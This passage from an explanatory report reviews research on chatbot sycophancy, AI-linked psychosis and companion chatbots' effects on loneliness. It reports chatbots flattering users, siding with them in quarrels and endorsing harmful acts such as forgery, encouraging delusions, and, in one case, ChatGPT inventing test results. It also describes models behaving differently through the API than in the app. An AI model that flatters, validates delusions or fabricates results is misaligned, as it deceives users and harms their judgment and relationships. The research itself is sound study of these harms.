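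GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the app, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often in the app. GPT-5 was somewhat worse in the app than through the API. A tester who used only the API would therefore have overestimated how much the newer model had improved. Even in the app, GPT-4o's score for bad behaviour was three times GPT-5's, though GPT-5 still flattered users and seldom disagreed with them.

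In their audit, Kirgis and colleagues also found that the same API model's behaviour completely reversed between tests two months apart. The study is small, its user was simulated, and its two graders agreed only moderately, so the exact ratios may not hold up. But its main finding raises doubt about whether DelusionEval and OpenAI's own published scores describe what a subscriber sees on a given day.

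Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London also tested chatbots with a simulated delusional user. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model tried to calm the user. That ranking broadly matches DelusionEval's, which is reassuring because the two teams used different conversations.

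### Whether chatbots cause delusions

The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, an interview with the Columbia psychiatrist Ragy Girgis, uses "AI psychosis" for people who develop delusions in association with heavy chatbot use and for people whose existing delusions deepen. The term is not a clinical diagnosis, and psychiatrists disagree about how much the chatbot is to blame.

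Some cases must be coincidental. More than a million people worldwide develop schizophrenia or a related disorder each year, according to Columbia Magazine. ChatGPT had 800 million users in late 2025. If they were typical of the world's eight billion people, about 100,000 of them would develop such a disorder within a year even if the chatbot had no effect. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, according to Santa Clara University. That would be 560,000 people, but the figure counts everyone who shows such signs while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause.

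The Columbia researchers see no reason to think that chatbot use alone can cause psychosis, and suspect that the people in the reported cases were already close to serious mental illness. Taylor, who had earlier diagnoses, fits that view. Other psychiatrists think chatbots can make an illness worse. Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse* reports that Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, wants doctors to ask about AI use "the way we ask about alcohol or sleep". A psychiatrist quoted in University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* compares chatbot-related delusions to those that one person picks up from another. Such shared delusions often end only when the two people are separated, and it is hard to separate someone from an app on their phone.

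One detailed case shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe a woman who became psychotic for the first time while using ChatGPT. She hoped it could digitally resurrect her dead brother, and it told her, "You're not crazy." She had also lost a lot of sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, and either can contribute to psychosis. Her delusions cleared up with medication. She later returned to ChatGPT, by then running on GPT-5, and found it "much harder to manipulate", but she fell ill again about three months later after losing sleep while travelling. The relapse is evidence against the chatbot being the main cause, but ChatGPT may still have shaped or prolonged the first episode.

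Brooks's case is harder to explain if only vulnerable people are affected. He had no psychiatric history, although he slept badly and used cannabis during the episode, and a condition can go undiagnosed. It is also unclear whether he had delusions, which the American diagnostic manual defines as fixed beliefs that do not change in the face of conflicting evidence. Brooks kept looking for conflicting evidence, and he gave up the belief within about half an hour of getting it from Gemini. For most of the three weeks, he relied on test results that ChatGPT had made up. On this reading, he was more like a fraud victim than a psychiatric patient, and other people without any illness could be deceived in the same way.

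Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that identified 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them, but notes written after the fact seldom show what came first. Dated chat logs could provide better evidence. If a user was already sleepless and grandiose before the chatbot endorsed anything, the chatbot cannot have started the episode, though it may have made it worse. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, hope to learn from such logs. To find out whether chatbots cause illness that would not otherwise have occurred, researchers would also need to compare people newly diagnosed with psychosis with similar people without it, using records of how both groups had used chatbots before the first symptoms appeared.

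## The Stanford experiments on personal conflicts

Many more people ask a chatbot who was right in a quarrel than come to believe, as Allan Brooks did, that they have overturned mathematics. They give the chatbot only their own side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often chatbots side with the user and how a single exchange affects the user's judgment. The researchers, from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, compared the verdicts of 11 models with those of people, then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

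### How often the models took the user's side

In one case the researchers gave the models, a Reddit user had found no bin in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. The top comment blamed the user, because visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o sided with the user and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

The researchers scored such answers with the action endorsement rate, the share of a model's explicit verdicts on a user's action that approve of it:

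action endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

GPT-4o's answer about the rubbish counts as approval. If a model approved of three such actions and disapproved of one, its rate would be 75%. A reply that only told the user where to find the nearest bin would not count either way. This measure is narrower than Cheng's earlier measure of social sycophancy, which covered five behaviours, including hedging.

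The study used three sets of prompts. The first consisted of general questions about personal matters, each of which a Reddit user or a professional advice columnist had already answered. The second came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The team chose only posts whose top comment said they were. The third consisted of statements in which people mentioned doing or planning something potentially harmful, such as forging a supervisor's signature or pretending to have posted documents.

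| Prompts | Number | People's endorsement rate | Models' average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice questions | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Harmful statements | 6,560 | not measured | 47% |

The 87% is an average of the figures for each model in an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), which has the same title.

### What "49% more often" means

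Cheng and colleagues summarise these results by saying that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* restates this as a model being "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm a user's view. On the advice questions, people's rate was 39%, and a rate 49% higher than that would be about 58%. The models actually averaged 87%, which is 48 percentage points above people's rate and more than twice as high.

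The Reddit posts show that the 49% is a gap in percentage points. According to Stanford (2026), the figure covers both the advice questions and the Reddit posts. People's rate on the Reddit posts was zero, and no rate can be 49% higher than zero. The gaps on the two sets were 48 and 51 percentage points, which average close to 49. The Decoder correctly gave the gaps for individual models on the advice questions in percentage points, from 38 to 55. The usual reading of the 49% as a relative increase understates how far the models' rate exceeded people's.

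### What the rate leaves out

The rate also overstates how readily the models approved, because it leaves out most of their answers. The median model gave an explicit verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. In its other replies, it either implied approval, for example by helping with a plan without commenting on it, or took no position. The researchers excluded these replies because they were harder to label consistently. Two students who checked the labels agreed on 84% of replies when choosing only between explicit approval and disapproval, but on just 49% when they also had to recognise implied approval and neutrality. However, the exclusions mean that each model's rate covers a different selection of questions, as does the human rate.

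In the earlier version's counts of all replies, however, the models explicitly approved of the user's action in about 25% of their answers to the advice questions, and people did so in 12%. Mistral-7B approved less often than people, and Qwen about as often. The two groups differed more in how often they explicitly disapproved, which people did in 19% of their answers and the models in only about 3%. Much of the endorsement rate therefore reflects reluctance to object. Myra Cheng, the lead author, made a similar point to Stanford: "By default, AI advice does not tell people that they're wrong".

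People's answers are not an ideal standard either. Most came from Reddit, where the researchers took the most popular reply, and readers may vote for harsh ones. One person asked for advice about growing close to a younger colleague who had a pregnant girlfriend. The human reply was "You're not just selfish. You're deluded." Claude praised the integrity of the user's decision to create some distance. A sensible friend might have said something between the two.

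The human rate for the Reddit posts was 0% because the team chose only posts whose top comment blamed the poster. Even a fair second group of readers would probably have cleared some of the posters. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so tossing a coin would have scored 50%, almost the same as their average of 51%. That figure alone cannot show whether the models were flattering people or were just poor judges of conflicts.

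The researchers ran two checks. When they let the models answer these posts freely, the average rate rose to 56%, so the forced choice did not cause the leniency. Their conclusion also held when they used the judgments of paid online workers instead of Reddit's. A further check would be to test the models on posts whose writers Reddit had cleared. A model answering at random would clear about half the writers in either group, whereas a flattering model would clear nearly all of those Reddit had cleared.

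The results for harmful statements need the most caution, because the researchers had no human answers to compare them with. The statements are single sentences cut from longer posts, and some are mild. One user said they didn't have to do anything, so they wouldn't, and GPT-5 called this "a powerful realization". Endorsement rates varied widely, from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek, and were based on a small minority of replies. GPT-5, for example, gave an explicit verdict on only 8% of the statements. Across all the models, about one reply in ten explicitly approved of the action, which is much lower than 47% but still worrying if the action is forgery.

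The team tested the models between March and August 2025, and most are now old. They included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and several small open models. The newest, GPT-5, scored 91% on the advice questions, the same as GPT-4o. OpenAI had reported a large fall in sycophancy between the two. In the raw counts, GPT-5 both objected to and approved of users' actions about twice as often as GPT-4o, so the ratio hardly changed, which helps explain the equal scores. Anthropic has since published sycophancy rates for Claude in real conversations.

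### Three experiments on quarrels

Chatbots' siding with users would do little harm if users discounted it, so the researchers next tested whether it changed people's judgment (experiments 2a, 2b and 3).

For study 2a, the researchers picked four conflicts from Reddit in which the top comment had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. In one, a man shares the news of his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house at Christmas, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. The brother's wife finds out and cries for the rest of the holiday. Each of the 804 participants imagined having written one of the posts and read a chatbot's reply. Half read GPT-4o's defence of the poster, and the other half read a reply in the same style that followed the Reddit comment's arguments. The researchers also varied the tone, so that some replies sounded like a close friend and others like a machine.

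Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. They rated, from 1 to 7, how right their behaviour had been and how strongly they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The average of the last three ratings measured their willingness to repair the relationship.

Study 2b repeated the experiment with 801 other people, using only the machine-like replies. An AI had written all of these replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them and told others that an AI had.

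In study 3, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. To take part, they had to have experienced something "very similar" to one of four examples, such as going to an ex's art show without telling a partner or leaving a sibling out of a party. The chatbot had two versions, both running on GPT-4o with instructions to be polite and empathic. One was also instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

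The table shows how the average ratings of people who received flattering replies differed from those of people who received critical ones.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2a: imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| 2b: imagined conflict, "human" or "AI" author | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
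| 3: live chat about a real conflict | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The points are easier to interpret than the percentages, because a scale that starts at 1 has no true zero. In the live chats, the results imply that people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 5.2 for being in the right, compared with 4.2 for those who talked to the critical one. Willingness to repair averaged about 4.4 after flattery and 4.9 after criticism. Both averages are above the midpoint of 4, so the flattered participants still leaned slightly towards making amends.

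The paper's confidence intervals allow a rough estimate of the effect sizes in the live chats. The effect on feeling in the right was moderate to large (d of about 0.6), and the effect on willingness to make amends was small (d of about 0.26). A random person from the flattered group would feel more in the right than one from the criticised group about 67% of the time, and would be less willing to make amends about 57% of the time.

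The live results are the better guide to ordinary use. Someone discussing her own sister knows what the sister is like and may have made up her mind long ago, while someone reading about a stranger's Christmas has only a paragraph to go on and may have no one else's opinion but the chatbot's. The smaller effects in study 3 are to be expected if people give a chatbot less weight when they know more themselves.

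None of the experiments tracked whether anyone later apologised. The closest measure was an exploratory analysis of messages that participants wrote, but never sent, to the other person in an imagined conflict. After critical replies, 75% of the messages apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after flattering replies. In study 2a, participants were also asked to explain why they were "in the right or in the wrong", which encouraged them to repeat the verdict they had just read.

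The researchers took all these measurements within minutes of the reply. A person might abandon the chatbot's verdict the next morning, or come back for more support and become more certain each time. Researchers have run trials lasting several weeks to study some of the longer-term effects of using chatbots for emotional support.

### Tone and an "AI" label made little difference

In study 2a, the friendly and machine-like replies had similar effects on how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends. The chatbot's verdict had a larger effect than its style, so making a chatbot sound less like a friend may not solve the problem.

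The researchers conclude that changing a chatbot's style is unlikely to work as a remedy. This is probably right, although the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Flattery reduced people's willingness to repair, and the confidence interval in the earlier version of the paper runs from a friendly tone deepening that fall by 0.65 points to reducing it by 0.22. A change of 0.65 points would be almost half the size of the main effect.

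Labelling the reply as AI did not protect people either. In study 2b, participants who thought the advice came from an AI rated it lower. They trusted its morals less, by about one point on the scale, and were less inclined to ask it again. But there was no significant difference in how far flattery swayed the two groups. Some laws and company policies require chatbots to disclose that they are machines. Disclosure may prevent other kinds of deception, but this result gives little reason to expect it to make users sceptical of praise.

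Flattery had a stronger effect on participants in study 2b who considered the adviser objective. This finding is weaker than the others because the researchers did not control which participants saw the adviser as objective. Someone who already liked the verdict might have called the adviser objective for that reason. In the live chats, about 7% of the people who talked to the flattering chatbot described it as objective or unbiased in their written comments, compared with 8% for the critical one. Users seem to have had trouble telling that the flattering chatbot had taken their side from the start.

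The transcripts suggest that flattery changes people's minds partly by rarely raising the other person's point of view. The flattering chatbot encouraged users to consider that view in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the critical one did. Users could try asking the chatbot to make the best case for the person they are angry with, though the experiments did not test this.

### Was it the praise or the criticism?

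In study 3, people rated themselves only after the chat, and every chatbot either flattered or criticized them. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the one-point gap in feeling right came from flattery. If participants would have rated themselves at 4.7 without a chat, then flattery raised the rating by half a point and criticism lowered it by the same amount. Flattery would account for the whole gap if that starting rating were 4.2, and for none of it if it were 5.2.

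Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group. They had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. For example, a user who asks "Was I wrong to leave her out?" and gets a list of ways to plan the next party may reasonably conclude that the answer is no.

A further experiment could address part of this problem by adding a third group, who would discuss their conflict with a chatbot given no special instructions, as most people use one. If this group's views ended up close to those of the people who got agreement, ordinary chatbots would already be flattering enough to affect judgment, and more agreement would change little. If its views fell between those of the other two groups, both agreement and criticism would have some influence.

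The Stanford team had no such group, but they checked how ordinary models would have replied. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversations from study 3, without the special instructions, and had them write the next reply at each turn. Both models approved of users' actions about as often as the flattering chatbot did. The flattering condition was therefore fairly realistic, although the experimental chatbot had written the earlier replies in each conversation, and models tend to imitate earlier replies.

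The critical condition was less realistic, because no company would sell a chatbot whose replies always put the user morally in the wrong. The team had also looked for conflicts in which reasonable people could take either side, and nobody had decided who was to blame in the participants' own quarrels. Some participants who felt more in the right after flattery may therefore have been in the right, and some who became more willing to apologise may have owed no apology. In studies 2a and 2b, at least, Reddit readers had judged the posters to be in the wrong.

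The live experiment is therefore stronger evidence that chatbots can shift people's moral judgment than that they make it worse. A chatbot would mislead some users whether it defended everyone or blamed everyone, but flattery is the greater concern in practice because commercial models err in that direction. An ideal experiment would use conflicts in which both people had given their accounts, and would test whether the chatbot moved users towards or away from an informed third person's judgment.

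Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to test models with measures like theirs before release. The endorsement rate would need changes first, because a developer could lower it by training a model to replace explicit approval with vague replies, which the rate doesn't count but users may take as approval. A better test would also count replies that fail to mention an obvious fault, although people find these harder to label consistently.

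### People preferred the chatbot that agreed

Participants rated the flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones. They also reported more trust in the flattering chatbot's competence and integrity. In studies 2a and 3, they were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

These differences are modest, but they matter for how companies train chatbots. In the live study, the effect size for quality was about 0.33. If one user of each chatbot were picked at random, the user of the flattering one would have given the higher rating about 59% of the time. Each participant saw only one chatbot, so participants did not choose between two answers. Still, the result resembles the slight preferences that reinforcement learning can turn into consistent behavior, and these participants were rating advice about their own lives. OpenAI saw a similar pattern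 in April 2025, when users in its A/B test seemed to like the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Anat Perry, a social psychologist who wrote the accompanying commentary in Science, *In defense of social friction* (2026), told Scientific American that the sycophantic comments are subtle and that "it makes us feel good". Friction with other people is unpleasant, but most people learn through it that they have hurt someone. Cheng told Stanford that she worries people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations. Her experiments each involved one reply or one short chat, so they cannot show whether this happens.

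### The dispute over the human baseline

In July 2026 Science published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (Meng, 2026), a letter from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University about the study, along with the researchers' reply. Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect and calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of training on users' preferences. His main objection is to the comparison with humans. A blog post that quotes more of the letter, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), includes his point that popular online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people treat each other in real life, where humans also flatter.

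This is a fair criticism of the comparison between models and people. A woman who complains to her best friend about her husband will probably hear that he is being unreasonable. If her friends approve of her actions 80% of the time, a chatbot that approves 87% of the time is only slightly more flattering than they are. It would still give a poor second opinion, and she may have gone to it because her friends usually agree with her.

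In their reply, Cheng and colleagues similarly argue that the right baseline depends on whether people treat a chatbot as an adviser, an editor, an assistant or a neutral outsider, and that the same person may use it as all of these. They chose third parties with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as objective. They concede that close friends might answer differently, and call it an open question whether that would widen or narrow the gap. Friends also have to live with the results of their advice, and a friend who encourages someone to cut off her sister may keep hearing about it for a year.

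Meng also warns that a less sycophantic chatbot might put people off by seeming less empathetic and being less pleasant to use. The reply cites study 2a, in which flattery swayed people with or without a friendly tone, as evidence that warmth and flattery are separable. But this does not answer the worry about popularity. In study 3, people liked the critical chatbot less even though it had instructions to be polite and acknowledge their feelings. This may be partly because it found fault with everyone, including people who had done nothing wrong. A chatbot that criticised only those who deserved it might lose less goodwill. A company could test this by comparing users' ratings of such a chatbot on the day with their ratings after they have spoken to the other person.

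## Weeks of emotional support: trials of loneliness, dependence and relationships

Cheng and colleagues measured people's views within minutes of one reply or short chat, but many users return to a chatbot several times a week. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies of how repeated flattery affects people's relationships with friends and family. The studies ran between January and April 2026 with 3,075 adults in the United States and included a three-week trial.

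All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The sycophantic version had instructions to agree with users and support their views. The neutral version took no side. Because GPT-4o tends to flatter even without instructions, a language model then edited the neutral version's replies to remove any validating remarks. Two of the studies added a challenging version, which questioned the user's reasoning. The neutral group, which the Stanford experiments lacked, let the researchers measure the effect of flattery on its own.

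### A chatbot in the place of a friend

In the first study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how much they would want various kinds of support with it, either from someone close to them or from a chatbot. They wanted understanding and care (d = 0.77), and validation and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64), much more from the person than from the chatbot. They wanted practical advice and new perspectives about equally from both.

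Another 391 people then talked to either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot about a problem. They rated the sycophantic one higher for understanding and care (d = 0.54) and for validation (d = 0.73), but no higher for practical advice. The sycophantic chatbot therefore supplied the kinds of support people had mainly wanted from friends and family.

In the third study, 592 people talked to one of the two chatbots and then imagined taking the same problem to a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). The researchers did not check whether anyone went on to have the conversation.

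### Twelve conversations in three weeks

For the three-week trial, the researchers recruited adults who matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. They randomly assigned people to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Each chatbot user had 12 conversations, choosing subjects from a list of 16. The researchers wrote each subject so that the user was considering, or had already done, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

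People who used the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between these inclinations was 0.37 points smaller, on a 7-point scale, than among people who used the neutral chatbot (d = 0.19). The sycophantic chatbot's users also felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. Commercial chatbots often have memory, which might strengthen the effect.

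Satisfaction with real social contact averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

This result compares two chatbots, so it doesn't show that chatbots in general make people less satisfied with their friends. Flattery may have lowered satisfaction, or the neutral chatbot may have raised it. The group without a chatbot does little to settle which, because its members answered only the first and last surveys, while the researchers tracked satisfaction weekly.

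Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, which the researchers had listed in advance but not as a main test. Of the four primary outcomes, only the preference for the chatbot's advice differed clearly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The sycophantic chatbot did not make people feel less understood by others, less willing to accept that they might be wrong, or more inclined to rate themselves above the average person. The three chatbots also did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being. The drop in satisfaction is worth taking seriously, but another team would need to replicate it before it could be considered established.

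### Why friends might seem less satisfying

Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends. In support, they estimate that the narrower gap between feeling understood by the chatbot and feeling understood by people accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. This estimate is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because the researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots but not to a narrow or wide gap. Someone who had quarrelled with a friend that week would probably report both a narrow gap and low satisfaction, whatever the chatbot said.

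Another possible explanation is that the chatbot turned users against the people they complained about. The researchers tested this in an additional preregistered study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no less able to take that person's perspective. This result also suggests that some of the effect in the Stanford experiments may have come from the criticism. However, the two teams asked different questions, and the chatbot might still turn users against others over twelve conversations.

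In the fifth study, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions, unlabelled and in random order, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version more often praised its objectivity.

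The researchers conclude that offering users a choice of personalities is unlikely to solve the problem. That seems right for choices based on first impressions, as these were, because each conversation had only three rounds and nobody had yet acted on the advice. But 45% of people preferred one of the other two versions, so a company that made its default less flattering would not go against the wishes of nearly all its users.

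### Compared with what?

Whether a chatbot relieves loneliness depends on what the person would have done otherwise, and trials have used very different comparisons. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and MIT, compared several ways of using ChatGPT with one another. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared Replika with word games. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes a trial by the university's Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues that compared a chatbot with a fellow student. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared Flourish, a well-being app, with a waiting list.

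| Trial | People and length | Chatbot use | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, 4 weeks | ChatGPT, at least 5 minutes a day | Text or voice; personal, impersonal or free topics | No significant difference between groups |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, 3 weeks | Replika, at least 10 minutes a day | Word games | No significant difference |
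| UBC | 296 new students, 2 weeks | "Sam", a supportive chatbot, daily | Texting a random student, or a one-sentence journal | Fell only among those texting a student |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 students, 6 weeks | Flourish, at least twice a week | Waiting list | Fell slightly faster with the app |

The Canadian trial comes closest to the choice a lonely person faces, since it compared talking to a chatbot with talking to a person and writing in a journal. Li's team designed the chatbot, Sam, to be an ideal friend who listened, validated feelings and checked in. Students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after journaling, but two weeks of talking to Sam reduced their loneliness no more than journaling did. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. Li suspects that students talking to Sam missed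 the chance to support someone else.

Her explanation is plausible, but the trial did not separate it from other possible explanations. The prospect of a real friendship with a fellow first-year student, someone to sit with in a lecture, may have helped as much as giving support did. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, points out that students have plenty of people around them and that chatbots could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she says that a starving person with nothing else to eat should eat the chips, but should not let them replace better food.

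Dunn's comparison fits the evidence on short-term relief. In a week-long experiment, De Freitas and colleagues (2024, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*) asked people how lonely they felt before and after each daily chat with an AI companion. Loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before the chats and about 7.6 points lower afterwards. But loneliness also declined over the week among people who had no chatbot, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring. A company that reported only its own users' improvement would be counting that decline as an effect of its chatbot.

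The trial by OpenAI and MIT has the same problem, because every group used ChatGPT. Guingrich and Graziano note in their review of earlier work that participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less, but either change might have happened anyway. Fang and colleagues reported some differences between voice and text and between topics in the first version of their paper, in March 2025, but found no significant effects of the assigned conditions in the revised version.

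### What Replika did in three weeks

Guingrich and Graziano's trial included a comparison group that did not use a chatbot. Three weeks of Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, on social health (measured by a questionnaire about relationships and belonging) or on how people thought the daily task had affected their relationships. This is good evidence against a large harm or benefit, but the trial could easily have missed a small one. Only 155 people completed it, split between two groups, which gave it about one chance in four of detecting an effect as small as the one on satisfaction in Ibrahim's trial.

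The researchers also asked participants how humanlike Replika seemed, for example whether it was conscious or could feel love. People who had wanted company more at the start tended to see it as more humanlike, and people who saw it as more humanlike were more likely to think it had helped their relationships. By the last day this second correlation was strong (0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match). But people who saw Replika as humanlike did not score higher on social health, so they may have been overestimating the benefit. Similar overestimates could mislead a company that asked its users whether a companion had improved their lives.

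On days 7 and 14, the Replika users reported a somewhat stronger wish for company and support than the people playing word games (about 1.9 against 1.5 on a 5-point scale). The difference had disappeared by day 21. The chatbot may have encouraged people to seek company, or left them wanting more support than it gave.

Replika was not especially habit-forming. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the people who had chatted with it said they had continued, compared with 62% of those who had played Wordle and similar games. However, the researchers had paid people to talk to Replika, and many of them might never have downloaded it otherwise. People who seek out a chatbot companion may find it much harder to give up, as some GPT-4o users did.

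### A growing preference for the chatbot

A person can start to depend on a chatbot before her loneliness or social life changes, if she begins to think of it first when something goes wrong. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined this in the OpenAI and MIT trial, where participants said at the start and the end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those free to choose their topics, the preference for humans fell by 5.4% and the preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among those assigned impersonal topics.

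ChatGPT had no instructions to act as a companion in this trial, and conversations could be as short as five minutes a day. Shi and colleagues argue that many people drift into emotional use without intending to. A worker might ask for help with a tense email, mention how angry he is with his colleague and get a sympathetic reply, so next time he begins by talking about his anger.

These figures agree with the narrower gap in Ibrahim's trial, which makes both findings more credible, but both teams asked people about their preferences and did not observe whom they turned to. The article by Shi and colleagues mainly argues for regulation, and it reports the changes without testing statistically whether they differed between topics. A shift in preference also does not necessarily mean dependence. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week trial with 149 people in which those encouraged to use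 chatbots socially became more attached to them but not more dependent, and came to enjoy spending time with other people more.

### Products built to support mental health

The clearest benefits come from products that psychologists designed for emotional support. In Flourish, a chatbot called Sunnie asks how the user feels, talks briefly about it and suggests an activity, such as writing in a journal, taking a walk or paying someone a compliment. The app is meant to send people back to their friends and communities.

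In autumn 2024, Cachia and colleagues randomly assigned students at three American institutions to use the app or join a waiting list. After six weeks, the app's users reported more positive feelings than the others (d = 0.33). Their loneliness had fallen a little faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience had grown. Mindfulness declined over the term in the waiting group but held steady among users. The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. The researchers attribute this partly to the students being mostly well to begin with.

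The researchers examined about a dozen outcomes, and six showed a significant benefit over time. If the app did nothing, chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average. But all six were close to the usual threshold for significance, and none would pass a strict correction for testing so many outcomes. The waiting-list comparison is also a limit, because students on the list know they are getting nothing. Some of the benefit may come from having any daily routine of reflection, since a one-sentence journal matched a supportive chatbot on loneliness in the Canadian trial.

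The team also had a stake in the outcome. Cachia and Zhao work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and Julian De Freitas advises the company and owns shares in it. De Freitas also led the study of companion apps' replies to farewells, in which Flourish did best. The researchers disclosed these ties, preregistered the trial and left recruitment and data collection to colleagues without such ties, but an independent trial would be stronger evidence.

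Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College since 2019, is meant for people who are already ill. Its makers trained it on conversations based on established psychotherapy methods, including cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder.

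Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% among Therabot's users, anxiety by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%. These figures compare users with themselves at the start of the trial, not with the people who had no access. People often join a trial when they feel worst, and many would improve without the chatbot. If the average depression score in a hypothetical trial fell from 20 to 10 among users and from 20 to 16 on a waiting list, the chatbot would account for only six of the users' ten points of improvement. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot did better than a waiting list for all three conditions. The trial did not compare it with a human therapist.

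Therabot's results don't show that ChatGPT or Replika would do as well. Heinz and colleagues note that companion chatbots can be very engaging, but their makers neither train nor evaluate them to treat clinical-level symptoms. Heinz, a psychiatrist, warned in 2025 that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health entirely on its own, and the team still held that view more than a year later. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the caution that such programs can endanger people in a crisis if no clinician oversees them.

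General chatbots can help with relationships too, if people use them to prepare for human contact. Dunn and two colleagues asked participants to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half then practised it with an AI, while the other half used the AI for something unrelated. Those who practised were more likely to go through with the real conversation, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Dunn thinks the practice mainly helped them work out how to begin.

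### Does loneliness lead to use, or use to loneliness?

In the trial by OpenAI and MIT, people who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and showed more emotional dependence, whichever group they were in. The researchers had randomly assigned the topic and the voice but not the amount of use beyond the daily minimum, so this finding is a correlation. Heavier use could have led to these problems or the problems to heavier use, or something else, such as depression or a failing marriage, may have led to both.

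Surveying the same people repeatedly can at least show which change tends to come first. Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times in a year for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 26% to 30% of respondents at each survey had used a chatbot for social purposes such as conversation or advice on life decisions.

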